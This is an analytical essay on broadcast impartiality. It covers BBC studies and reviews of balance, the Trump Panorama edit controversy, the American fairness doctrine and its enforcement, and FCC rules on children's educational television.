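In 2007 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*, a report by the documentary maker John Bridcut. Journalists had treated impartiality as a seesaw, with one speaker on each end. Bridcut argued that many disputes no longer have two opposite sides, since "one opinion is not necessarily the exact opposite of another". He preferred to compare impartiality to a wagon wheel, the diagram cricket broadcasters use to show where a batsman has hit the ball, with spokes of different lengths running in all directions.

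In a seesaw debate about immigration, one guest wants more of it and another wants less. The wagon wheel might add a farmer who can't find fruit pickers, an asylum seeker who isn't allowed to work, and a head teacher with forty new pupils who speak little English. These people don't contradict one another, and a listener who hears them all learns more about the subject. However, an editor can check the balance between two sides by timing them, but nobody can say how many perspectives a wagon wheel needs or how much time each should get.

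The BBC adopted Bridcut's recommendations as editorial policy. Five years later the Trust paid researchers, most of them at Cardiff University, to find out whether BBC journalists had changed their practice. *Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism* (Wahl-Jorgensen, Berry and colleagues, 2017) compared coverage of immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with the EU from 15 October to 15 November in both 2007 and 2012. The researchers found 500 relevant stories in weekday editions of programmes such as *News at Ten* and *Today*, and on the BBC News website. They coded up to 16 sources in each story, 2,165 in total, counting people and organisations that the story quoted or referred to.

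Ten coders recorded what kind of person each source was, the source's party where they could determine it, and the length of any quotation. Two coders tested the scheme on 5% of the sample and agreed more than 80% of the time on every measure the study reports. The researchers dropped one measure, the nationality of sources, because agreement was too low.

Some of the 80% agreement could be luck. About half of the sources were political, so two people who labelled half of them "political" at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement of 80% is 30 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives a score of 0.6 on a common scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coding this reliable can reveal large differences between the years, but differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

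| | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of all sources* | | |
| Political sources | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Members of the public | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Academics and other experts | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| *Share of sources with a known party* | | |
| Conservative | 41.0% | 48.4% |
| Labour | 45.0% | 26.3% |
| All others, including joint coalition sources | 14.0% | 25.3% |

Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues concluded that the BBC had failed to move to the wagon wheel and that politicians had become more dominant. They also found that politicians tended to appear early in a story and the public late. Politicians made up 53% of the first eight sources and members of the public 8%, but the public's share was 28% among the ninth to sixteenth sources. Members of the public mostly got ten seconds or less, and usually reacted to a debate politicians had already framed.

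The story with the most sources in the 2007 online immigration sample illustrates the habit of pairing opposing views. It quoted the immigration minister and then the minister's Conservative counterpart. The reporter then added a second opposing pair from outside party politics, an analyst from a centre-left think tank and the chairman of a group that campaigns against high immigration.

The evidence that politicians became more dominant is weaker than the headline figures suggest. EU stories relied on politicians more than the other stories did, and they grew from 34% of the sample in 2007 to 50% in 2012. Within EU stories, politicians' share of sources rose from 65% to 79%. But if stories on all three subjects had about the same number of sources, politicians' share in the other stories fell from about 41% to about 30%. Part of that fall may be because many of the religion stories in 2012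 were about the choice of a new Archbishop of Canterbury and quoted clergy. The study gives good evidence that politicians dominated the news in both years, but the change between them is a poor basis for concluding that the BBC got worse.

The party figures caused more public argument because the BBC's critics usually accuse it of leaning left. The change of government, from Labour in 2007 to a Conservative-led coalition in 2012, may help explain the shift towards the Conservatives, since reporters quote ministers because ministers make decisions. The governing party came first in both years, but Labour's lead in 2007 was 4 percentage points and the Conservatives' lead in 2012 was 22. Suppose that being in government adds the same number of points whichever party governs, and that being Conservative also adds a fixed number. Governing would then be worth 13 points and being Conservative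 9, since 13 minus 9 is 4 and 13 plus 9 is 22.

That sum shows that the change of government can't easily explain the whole gap, but it doesn't prove bias. The mix of stories had also changed, and Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues note that the Conservative leader, David Cameron, was widely seen as a better media performer than his Labour rivals. Two months of coverage, five years apart, aren't enough to separate these causes, but repeating the count under later governments would help.

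Much of the fall in the two main parties' combined share, from 86% to 75%, came from 24 Scottish National Party sources in 2012, mostly in online stories about whether an independent Scotland could stay in the EU. Without them, the two main parties' share would have been 82%, so the fall is weaker evidence of progress towards the wagon wheel than it first appears.

Counting sources also measures the range of voices better than the range of views, because a Conservative who wants to leave the EU gets the same code as one who wants to stay. The researchers read selected items to look for a wider range of opinion, and found it mostly online and in the phone-in *Your Call*. In a second study for the Trust, they found that party politicians also dominated the news on ITV and Channel 4. This suggests that the habit is common across British journalism and that a new sentence in the BBC's guidelines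 was unlikely to end it.

### False balance

Giving two sides equal time can mislead an audience when nearly all the evidence supports one of them. If 97 of 100 specialists agree and a programme invites one from each side, viewers see an even split. Critics call this false balance. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues cite climate change and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as cases where reporting both sides concealed a scientific consensus.

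The geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the Trust in 2011. He judged it good on the whole but thought the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. He illustrated this with a parody in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is probably around four and a half.

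Due weight already allows an editor to give a weak claim little or no time, so Jones did not need a new rule to fix this. But the editor has to know which claims are weak, so being fair to opinions on a scientific question requires a view about the facts. A political reporter on a deadline may feel safer booking a second guest than judging the claims. The Trust later reported that about 200 senior staff had attended workshops on the subject.

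The problem recurred in August 2017, when the former chancellor Nigel Lawson told the *Today* programme, wrongly, that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the presenter did not challenge him. The BBC's complaints unit upheld complaints about the interview, and in 2018 Ofcom found that it had breached its accuracy rules.

In September 2018 Fran Unsworth, then the BBC's director of news, sent staff guidance on climate change, which the website Carbon Brief published. Under the guidance, staff didn't need to include people who deny climate change to be impartial, just as they wouldn't invite someone to dispute the score of a finished football match. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do about it. This distinction is sensible because agreement among scientists about what causes warming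 doesn't settle who should pay for reducing it. The guidance is harder to apply when one sentence mixes science and policy, as when a minister calls a policy "what the science demands".

### What expert readers found

Economists often disagree about facts as well as values, so an editor can't simply defer to them. According to Chakelian (2022), 24 economists wrote to the BBC on 28 November 2020 after Laura Kuenssberg, then its political editor, described the national credit card as "maxed out". They feared that comparing the government to a household misled the public about how public finances work. In 2022 the BBC's board commissioned a review of its coverage of taxation, public spending, government borrowing and debt.

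By then the board had promised regular reviews of whole subjects, known as thematic reviews. The promise came out of a 2021 report on the BBC's editorial culture, led by Nicholas Serota, a board member. That report followed an inquiry that found the reporter Martin Bashir had used deceit to secure a *Panorama* interview with Princess Diana in 1995. The review of economic coverage was the first thematic review.

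Michael Blastland, a journalist, and Andrew Dilnot, an economist, wrote the report. They had created the Radio 4 statistics programme *More or Less*. Nieman Lab's *This report sees journalistic “bias” less as partisanship and more as relying* (2023) says they surveyed 11,000 items from October 2021 to March 2022, concentrated on about 1,000 of them, and interviewed more than 100 people inside and outside the BBC. They also commissioned audience research, Press Gazette reported.

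The reviewers liked much of the coverage and found no consistent lean towards a party. The faults they did find "lean left and right", according to *BBC Impartiality Review Published* (2023), a summary from Nuffield College, the Oxford college that Dilnot headed. Some reporters seemed to assume that government debt is simply bad, which usually favours the right. People outside the BBC also noticed an assumption that more public spending is good, which usually favours the left. Such errors could cancel out in a count of favourable treatment by party and give the BBC a perfect score, though each would still have misled people.

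Counting parties would also miss topics the parties don't discuss. The BBC covered income tax much more than value-added tax (VAT), a tax on most purchases. But the poorest third of British residents pay no income tax, while everyone pays VAT. People in Wales pay 11% more in VAT than in income tax, while Londoners pay more than twice as much in income tax as in VAT. An interview that gives Labour and the Conservatives five minutes each on income tax is balanced between the parties, but it adds to coverage that neglects VAT, the tax that matters most to many poorer people. Reporters who follow politicians rarely mention VAT because politicians rarely propose changing it. Blastland and Dilnot noticed a similar gap in transport coverage, where trains and planes got far more attention than buses, although more people ride buses.

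They also objected to phrases such as the government "will have to" cut spending, which present a political choice as a necessity. A coder who notes only who is speaking would miss this, because the speaker is a BBC reporter who represents no party.

The BBC reported that most participants in the audience research had no opinion on whether its coverage of these subjects was impartial, because they "didn't know what the stories meant". Blastland and Dilnot thought impartiality should include making stories clear to people of all backgrounds, since a balanced argument is of little use to someone who can't follow it.

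The results of a close reading like this depend heavily on who does it. Two other economists might have challenged a different set of assumptions, whereas the Cardiff coders followed a written scheme that others could apply to new material and compare results. The VAT finding is more reliable than some of the others because anyone can check it against tax receipts and a count of stories. It would make sense for experts to find such gaps first and for coders then to track whether they close.

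### The Prescott memo

The thematic reviews went to the BBC's Editorial Guidelines and Standards Committee, a group of board members with outside advisers. Two of these advisers, the former political journalist Michael Prescott and the former *Financial Times* journalist Caroline Daniel, later disagreed in public about whether the committee's work changed anything.

Their dispute became national news because of a single edit. About a week before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs series *Panorama* broadcast a film about Donald Trump. The film joined two parts of his 6 January 2021 speech, spoken more than fifty minutes apart, so that he seemed to say he would walk to the Capitol with his supporters and "fight like hell". It left out his call for a peaceful demonstration (Martin, 2025, *BBC bosses resign amid fury over Trump documentary edit*).

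The complaints system didn't catch the edit because viewers couldn't see the join. Prescott thought the film one-sided and asked for a check on it, but he hadn't noticed the edit, and neither had Damian Hinds, one of the MPs who later questioned him. David Grossman, a former BBC reporter who did research for the committee, spotted it. He had covered the election campaign himself.

The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that Grossman reported to the standards committee in January 2025 and that BBC managers replied in writing in May that they saw no problem with the programme. According to the board member Caroline Thomson, the managers argued that the edit conveyed the gist of a speech in which Trump said "fight" 15 times and mentioned peace once. Members of the standards committee disagreed with one another. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, told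 MPs that the committee "wrongly let it rest" because nobody had formally complained.

Prescott's term ended in the summer. He wrote the board a 19-page memo about this and other cases, and later sent it to Ofcom and the government. The *Telegraph* obtained it within days, and about 500 complaints followed. The BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November 2025. The next day Shah apologised for giving the impression that Trump had made a direct call for violent action.

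The BBC's guidelines already told programme makers not to intercut material if this created a "materially misleading impression of events". An internal check found the problem ten months before the apology, but the BBC had no procedure for settling a disagreement between the person who did the check and the managers whose work he had checked.

Prescott told MPs that this was typical. He said that after the review of tax and spending, interviewers were supposed to ask anyone who demanded more public money what the trade-off was. He called this a recommendation, although Blastland and Dilnot had declined to write a formal list of recommendations. He asked whether editors would use a checklist after each programme to see if interviewers had asked this, and was told not to worry because everyone at the BBC had read the report. None of the BBC staff he then asked had read it, and few had heard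 of it.

Daniel gave MPs a different account, saying that the BBC had reviewed individual programmes, added impartiality to the way it judged editors' performance, and expanded training. Madeleine Sumption, who led a thematic review of migration coverage, had spent another year advising BBC journalists around the country. Shah added that Dilnot had gone round the newsroom explaining the tax review.

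They also differed over a BBC story that insurers charged people from ethnic minorities more because of their ethnicity, which Grossman found untrue. Daniel pointed to new training in probability and new staff on the data team. Prescott wanted an inquest into how so many editors had approved the story, and said the standards committee never received one.

Daniel's and Prescott's testimony is mostly compatible. Daniel described what the BBC did to change its journalism, and Prescott doubted that the journalism had changed. Neither offered measurements of output. Prescott relied on a handful of conversations and follow-up reports that he remembered as lukewarm. The BBC could settle the matter for at least one of the reforms with a small study. It could take 200 interviews from before the tax review and 200 from after it in which a guest asked for more spending, and have coders record whether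 the interviewer asked who would pay. If the share of interviewers who asked had risen from 20% to 35%, samples of that size would almost certainly detect the change.

MPs also questioned whether the memo was impartial. Prescott had left out Grossman's view that the BBC's coverage of the US election was "generally excellent". He replied that he had written a private call to action and had no reason to fill it with praise. He also acknowledged a friendship with Robbie Gibb, who sat on the board and the committee and had once run communications for a Conservative prime minister. These are good reasons not to treat the memo as a balanced audit of the BBC, but they don't weaken its criticism of the edit, for which the BBC apologised. Prescott told MPs that he didn't think the BBC was institutionally biased.

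In December 2025 the BBC published two reviews. Nation.Cymru's *BBC’s editing guidelines can remain unaltered in wake of Trump edit* (2025) reports that Peter Johnston, the BBC's director of editorial complaints and reviews, concluded that the editing guidelines needed no change and that the BBC had acted on more of Prescott's points than the memo acknowledged. The other review covered the standards committee. The BBC said the committee would concentrate on major editorial risks, staff at the right level would deal promptly with individual queries, and possible systemic problems would get a deeper review. This should stop a disputed edit from waiting months for a committee meeting. But someone will still have to decide whether a mistake is isolated or a sign of a systemic problem, which Prescott and the managers couldn't agree on.

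Trump sought up to $10 billion in damages. In a February 2026 interview, Turness said the edit fell below the BBC's standards but was not a sign of institutional bias, according to Semafor's *BBC News CEO who resigned over edit of Trump speech rejects charge* (2026).

### Why audiences and content studies disagree

Six months before the resignations, 70% of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy and 68% for trust, according to Ofcom figures reported by the trade publication IBC. Perceptions of impartiality had fallen in 2023/24, when Ofcom found no impartiality complaint worth investigating. Ofcom said many of the causes did "not directly relate to the BBC's news and current affairs output", as quoted by David Lloyd Radio.

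People who answer a survey about the BBC's impartiality are judging an institution, and they may have its managers, presenters or licence fee in mind. In March 2023 the BBC took the football presenter Gary Lineker off air for a few days over a tweet about asylum policy. A row like that can change people's answers even if the BBC's news bulletins stay the same.

Viewers also judge the same report differently. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed American students television news reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Because of it, coverage that leaned somewhat to one side could still attract complaints from both. This undermines a defence broadcasters like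 to use, that complaints from both sides show they have got the balance right.

No viewer sees a representative sample of the BBC's output, either. Researchers can add up a month of coverage, but a viewer may see one interview and miss the one that balanced it. Viewers also can't see many of the faults that experts find. They can't notice a missing story about VAT, and few will question the household analogy if they have heard it all their lives.

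Surveys are still useful because they measure whether audiences trust the BBC, which content studies can't. A broadcaster that half the country distrusts will struggle to inform that half, however fair its reporting. The danger is that editors start to manage the perception directly. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues quote Robert Peston, who was a senior BBC journalist, as saying that the BBC was so anxious about seeming left-wing that it often veered to the right. Another BBC journalist told them that four of his or her five editors had been "acutely conscious" of the left-wing reputation and inclined to counter it. These are two people's impressions, but complaints of bias could plausibly create a bias in the other direction this way.

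The BBC's 2025 guidelines moved impartiality ahead of accuracy in their running order, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. That June, the BBC dropped *Gaza: Doctors Under Attack*, a documentary it had commissioned, because showing it "risked creating a perception of partiality". Channel 4, which is subject to the same Ofcom rules on due impartiality, broadcast it the following month.

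## The American fairness doctrine and enforcement by complaint

The BBC dropped its Gaza documentary for fear of seeming partial. American broadcasters complained for decades that a federal policy called the fairness doctrine pushed them into similar decisions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations in the United States, applied the doctrine to both commercial and public stations from 1949 to 1987. It relied on complaints to enforce the doctrine and did not set quotas or monitor programmes.

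### The duties to cover and to balance

The FCC's *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees* (1949) required stations to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance (the coverage duty) and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on those issues (the balance duty). A station had to look for opponents rather than wait for them to ask for airtime, though it could go ahead if they declined to appear.

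The fairness doctrine let stations choose the issues, the format, the shades of opinion worth including and the people to voice them, and the FCC asked only whether their choices were reasonable. Opposing views didn't need equal time. They could also appear in a different programme, which Britain's due impartiality rules restrict more tightly.

In 1967 the FCC added two narrower rules. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue had to offer that person time to reply. A station that endorsed a candidate had to offer time to the candidate's opponents.

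### From 10,301 complaints to six rulings

Anyone could complain, but the FCC expected complainants to build the case themselves. They had to name the station and the date, define the issue, explain why it was controversial and important, and summarise the views broadcast. They also had to give grounds for believing that the station had not aired contrasting views in its overall programming. That was the hardest part, since almost no one hears everything a station broadcasts.

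The American Security Council Education Foundation, which wanted stronger defences, transcribed a year of the *CBS Evening News* and sorted the relevant sentences by viewpoint to support a fairness complaint. About 62% suggested that the threat to the United States was smaller than the government thought or that the government should do less about it, and under 4% suggested the opposite. The FCC rejected the complaint because "national security" covered too many separate issues, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most challenges to the FCC, agreed in 1979. Showing a pattern across a year of news was not enough, because a complaint had to concern a single well-defined issue.

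The FCC logged 10,301 contacts about fairness in fiscal year 1980, according to *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984). It asked broadcasters to respond in 28 cases and ruled against them in six, or about one for every 1,700 contacts. Most of the contacts were phone calls, which the FCC did not pursue without documents. Only 1,000 to 2,000 letters arrived in a typical election year, so a more realistic success rate is between 0.3% and 0.6%. Complainants could appeal to the full Commission, but the Commission upheld its staff's decision in all 18 fairness appeals from 1979 to 1981.

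The procedure worked best when the imbalance was easy to count. In spring 1980 the San Francisco station KKHI ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent control and apparently nothing against it. The FCC gave the station four days to answer a complaint and then rejected its explanation. Within three weeks of the FCC's first letter, KKHI had given the opponents 42 free advertisements.

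A dispute about motorcycle helmets went less well. In September 1979 CBS broadcast a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety, and a motorcyclists' group complained that it was unfair to opponents of compulsory helmets. Nineteen months later, the FCC counted 30 seconds in favour of helmets and 15 seconds against, and found that CBS had not been unreasonable. It did not consider whether an anonymous rider was a fair match for an engineer who had held the world motorcycle speed record. Rowan explains that the FCC avoided judging the quality of a presentation because this would have intruded on editing. Timing each side avoided that intrusion but couldn't settle whether the report was unfair.

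The usual penalty was a letter of admonition or a request to explain how the station would restore balance. Only two stations lost their licences in cases that involved fairness. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a conservative religious station in Pennsylvania, partly because its hosts were hostile to guests who disagreed with them. An appeals court upheld the refusal, but because the owners had misrepresented their plans. The other was WLBT, a segregationist television station in Mississippi.

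### Red Lion and the case for treating stations differently

In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free airtime to reply. The station refused, but the FCC ordered it to comply, and in 1969 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*.

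The Court reasoned that because more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, the government has to grant licences to some and refuse them to others. Those who get a licence hold it on behalf of the public and have no constitutional right to keep everyone else's opinions off the air. The right of viewers and listeners to hear a range of views therefore comes before the broadcaster's right to choose what to air.

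Broadcasters warned that stations would respond to the doctrine by avoiding controversy. The Court called this danger "at best speculative" and noted that the FCC could insist on coverage. But the Court said it could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the amount and quality of coverage.

Five years later the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers, because it expected the law to make editors avoid controversy. It had found much the same prediction speculative when broadcasters made it. The two decisions are hard to reconcile unless scarcity changes how editors respond to a penalty.

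In 1974 the FCC found no credible evidence that the doctrine discouraged discussion of controversial issues, but the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that it did. The report also concluded that the growing number of media outlets made the doctrine unnecessary, and that enforcing it drew the government into judging programmes. The FCC left the doctrine in place for the time being because Congress might have made it law in 1959, but an appeals court decided in 1986 that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to make it law, President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abolished the doctrine in August 1987.

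The courts never settled whether the doctrine had become unconstitutional. As Magarian (2012) notes, the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 1989 on the narrower ground that the FCC could reasonably find that the doctrine didn't serve the public interest. In 2000 the same court ordered the FCC to drop the rules on personal attacks and political editorials too.

### Did stations avoid controversy?

The two duties gave stations uneven incentives. The FCC presumed that stations met the coverage duty and only once found that a station had failed to cover a particular issue, in a 1976 case about strip mining in West Virginia. Nearly all complaints concerned balance, and a station could attract one by covering any controversial issue, even if it was free to ignore that issue. A cautious manager could therefore cover a few unavoidable subjects and skip the rest.

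Defending against a complaint could be expensive even for a station that won. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent at least $20,000 and about 480 hours of staff time on a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue. The legal bill equalled 4% of the combined annual profits of the city's three television stations. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a documentary about pensions.

Such cases were rare, however. KREM's bill would have been about $40,000 in 1980 prices. If all 28 cases that the FCC put to broadcasters in 1980 had cost that much, the average for the roughly 10,000 stations on the air would have been about $110. This average leaves out the cost of settling complaints privately and understates the risk for stations that specialised in controversy, but it suggests that fear of litigation alone should not have silenced most stations.

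The FCC relied mainly on broadcasters' own accounts. The National Association of Broadcasters, which wanted the doctrine abolished, submitted 45 examples, some of them anonymous. A California radio station had cancelled a series on religious cults, and a Pennsylvania station had dropped one on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith. Critics called this testimony self-serving. The FCC replied that a journalist who admits to timidity risks professional embarrassment. That is true, but a manager may also find it less embarrassing to blame the government than to admit that a series was dull or likely to upset advertisers.

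Evidence from the doctrine's supporters is more convincing. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners use the doctrine, described a coalition that wanted a deposit on drink containers in California. The coalition wrote to all 500 stations in the state, demanding two free advertisements for every one the industry bought and urging stations to refuse the industry's advertisements altogether. Fewer than a third of the stations sold the industry any airtime. The stations had a financial reason to refuse, because under a 1963 ruling they might have to broadcast the other side free if it couldn't pay.

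This is good evidence that the doctrine reduced paid political advertising. It is weaker evidence about the doctrine's effect on journalism, because a reply there doesn't use up time that a station could have sold. It also isn't obvious that voters were worse informed if they saw fewer advertisements from the richer side.

Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, compared radio station formats before and after the doctrine's repeal. They found that news, talk and other informational formats grew from about 7% of AM stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995, and concluded that the doctrine had suppressed this kind of programming.

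But radio was changing in other ways. Music had moved to FM, which sounds better, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites had also made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's conservative programme went national in 1988, a year after the repeal. Music's move to FM can't easily explain the timing on its own, since FM had overtaken AM in listening by about 1980. Satellite distribution is harder to rule out. The repeal applied to every station at once, so no stations remained under the doctrine for comparison. The repeal and satellite distribution may also have worked together, because under the doctrine a station that bought a partisan national show would have had to find replies to it.

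Counting formats also measures only the amount of talk. A station that replaced music with twelve hours of conservative talk would raise the total even if it never aired a liberal view. The repeal could therefore have increased discussion across the market while reducing the range of views on individual stations, which the balance duty protected.

### Civil rights and public health

Supporters of the doctrine thought it gave people without a station or much money a way to be heard. Their best example was WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi, that sometimes cut off network reports about civil rights. When James Meredith tried to enrol as the University of Mississippi's first black student, WLBT's general manager went on air to urge white people to rally at the campus and keep him out. The United Church of Christ and local residents challenged the station's licence in 1964.

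The FCC renewed the licence anyway, at first for one year. The D.C. Circuit had to intervene twice. It first ruled that ordinary viewers could contest a renewal, and later ordered the FCC to cancel this one. The WLBT case shows how a fairness duty could help an excluded public, but the church and the judges did more to achieve this than the regulator did.

The doctrine also brought anti-smoking messages to television. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, complained to the FCC that a station ran advertisements that made smoking look attractive but gave too little time to its dangers. In June 1967 the FCC applied the doctrine to cigarette advertising, in a letter that Kahn reprints in *Documents of American Broadcasting*. Stations then had to broadcast health warnings free, and cigarette consumption per adult fell over the next three years. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from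 January 1971, which also ended the stations' obligation to carry the warnings.

Support for the doctrine crossed party lines. In 1985, the National Rifle Association and the oil company Mobil both asked the FCC to keep it, although they had trouble buying airtime for their opinions. They presumably valued the chance to answer their critics.

### Political use of complaints

In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment*, Friendly (1975) traced the fight over Red Lion to a Democratic campaign against right-wing radio, although it had looked like one journalist's defence of his reputation. The party had helped the journalist, Cook, with his work, and its allies monitored hostile programmes and demanded time to reply. Bill Ruder, a former official in the Kennedy administration, told Friendly that the aim was to make such broadcasts too expensive for stations to continue. A neutral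 FCC procedure was enough for this, as long as one side complained much more than the other and each complaint cost the station money.

Richard Nixon's White House put pressure on the FCC. Aides asked its chairman for transcripts of what network commentators had said after a presidential news conference, and after the 1972 election Nixon pushed for challenges to the *Washington Post*'s television licences. Rowan, a former NBC correspondent who opposed content rules, still judged that regulation had been less partisan than it could have been.

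Two related rules outlived the doctrine. Under the equal opportunities rule, a station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer an equal opportunity to rivals for the same office. Congress exempted genuine news programmes in 1959, so an interview on the evening news doesn't oblige a station to invite every minor candidate. The news distortion policy forbids stations from deliberately falsifying news. The FCC has traditionally required evidence of intent beyond the broadcast itself, such as an internal memo, because otherwise it would have to judge ordinary editing decisions.

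Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman of the FCC in January 2025, has used both more aggressively. Within days he revived a complaint his predecessor had just dismissed, which accused CBS of distorting an interview with Kamala Harris by broadcasting different parts of the same answer on two programmes. He also revived complaints against ABC and NBC stations, but not a challenge to a Fox station's licence over false claims about the 2020 election, which his predecessor had dismissed at the same time. The cases raised different legal questions, but his choice fits the pattern critics of content rules had warned about.

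In 2026 the FCC questioned whether ABC's daytime talk show *The View* still qualified for the news exemption from the equal-time rule. Jacobson (2026), in *Carr's FCC ABCs*, reported that Carr promised to "follow the facts and the law". Tani (2026), in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that the show had booked fewer candidates since February, although midterm elections were due in November. The rule is meant to give candidates equal access, but it may have left viewers with fewer candidate interviews.

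The FCC also ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply early for licence renewals not due until at least 2028. It said ABC had failed to provide documents for an investigation of its diversity practices. In July, however, Carr said ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by Trump would also count in the review (Rowe, 2026, *Carr says ABC decision to not broadcast Trump speech will factor in*).

ABC sued, and on 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the review. She found that the early proceedings were enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026). Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026) reported in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* that she refused a broader order against informal threats because ABC had not specified what those threats might be. The FCC said the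 decision was wrong on the facts and the law, and that it expected to win the case.

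## American rules on educational television for children

Three years after the FCC abolished the fairness doctrine, Congress passed the *Children's Television Act of 1990*, which required the FCC to consider, when a station applied to renew its licence, how far the station had "served the educational and informational needs of children". The station's output had to include programmes "specifically designed" to serve those needs. Congress didn't define the needs or set a number of hours, but it did limit advertising during children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes an hour on weekdays.

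### What stations called educational

The FCC's first rules, in 1991, added few requirements. Walsh (1991) reported that stations had to document their efforts for children but that the FCC set no minimum amount of programming. The FCC counted a programme as educational if it furthered a child's "positive development" in any respect, including social and emotional needs, so almost any story in which friends make up or a villain loses would qualify.

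In 1992 the Center for Media Education, a group that lobbied for better children's television, examined licence renewal applications from 58 stations. Stations had listed *The Jetsons*, *Super Mario Brothers* and *GI Joe* as educational, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'GI Joe' as Educational TV?*. One station summarised *Bucky O'Hare*, a cartoon about a rabbit who captains a spaceship, as "Good-doer Bucky fights off the evil toads from aboard his ship", and listed its themes as social consciousness and responsibility. In a filing for *Chip 'n' Dale Rescue Rangers*, a station said one episode taught the rewards of teamwork.

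A lobby group has reason to publicise the silliest examples, but academic researchers also found weak claims. In *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, Kunkel and Canepa examined 48 stations that applied for renewal in 1992. The stations claimed an average of about three and a half hours a week of programmes specifically designed to educate children, but many of these programmes had doubtful educational value. A three-hour weekly quota without a better definition of educational programming would therefore have changed nothing at the average station.

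Stations also risked little by submitting a weak filing. Campaigners told Education Week (1992) that the law had "no teeth" because the FCC almost never took away a licence over programming.

### The three-hour rule

In 1993 the FCC suggested a guideline of one hour of educational programmes during the week and another at the weekend. According to Education Week (1993), the National Association of Broadcasters objected that Congress had "clearly rejected the concept of quotas". The association had also complained that stations didn't know what qualified as educational, a problem that a quota alone would not have fixed.

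The FCC eventually supplied both a number and a definition. A congressional committee had written that it did not intend the law to require "a quantification standard". In 1991 the FCC had read this as ruling out quotas, but in 1996 it decided that the committee had only made them optional. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) set out what a programme needed to count as "core" educational programming. Most of the requirements answered something stations had been doing, and the FCC loosened several of them in 2019:

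| Requirement adopted in 1996 | Problem it addressed | Rule since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours a week, averaged over six months | Some stations showed very little and used the time for more profitable programmes | Three hours a week, or 156 hours a year |
| Education is a "significant purpose" | Stations claimed entertainment with a short message added at the start or end | Unchanged |
| Shown between 7am and 10pm | About 20% of educational programmes went out before 7am | 6am to 10pm |
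| Scheduled every week | Parents could easily miss one-off programmes | Up to 52 of the 156 hours can be irregular |
| At least 30 minutes long | Short items between programmes rarely appeared in listings | Those 52 hours can include short items |
| Written educational aim and target age | Stations relied on entertainment and general-audience programmes | Target age only |
| Label on air and notice to programme guides | Parents didn't know which programmes stations were counting | Public stations no longer need the on-air label |

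The FCC explained that stations had favoured the early morning because educational programmes for children attract small audiences that advertisers pay little to reach. A station that has to show these programmes loses the least money when few adults are watching. On weekdays in November 1995, 1.3 million children were watching television at 6am and 5.1 million at 7am.

Three hours was formally a guideline. A station that met it could count on FCC staff to approve that part of its renewal. A station that fell slightly short could show an equal commitment through a mix of specials and short items, but few tried because nobody knew how much would be enough. For most stations the guideline therefore worked as a quota, and repeats counted towards it.

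Most of these requirements are easy to check, like the details of the BBC's regional quotas. The exception is "significant purpose", the only one that concerns whether a programme is meant to teach. The FCC said it would normally rely on broadcasters' "good faith judgment" about this and review their claims only as a last resort. It expected parents to challenge false claims with the help of the labels and public reports. It rejected a proposal to require stations to use independent educational advisers because it did not want to intrude on programming decisions.

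This restraint helped the rule pass. Commissioner James Quello thought three hours was reasonable but feared the rule would set a precedent for restricting free speech. He agreed to the final version in *Re: Report and Order on Children's Television Programming Rules* (1996), after objecting to the "overregulatory micromanagement" of an earlier draft.

The FCC later reviewed reports from 130 commercial stations for 1997 to 1999 and found that stations were meeting the guideline, according to HispanicAd's *FCC Study* (2000). These self-reports showed how many hours each station claimed, but not what children learned.

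### Independent ratings

Coders at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, watched episodes and judged whether the lesson was clear and central to the story, whether it involved the viewer and whether a child could apply it elsewhere. In 1997–98, the rule's first season, they rated about a quarter of the commercial programmes that stations labelled educational as only minimally educational.

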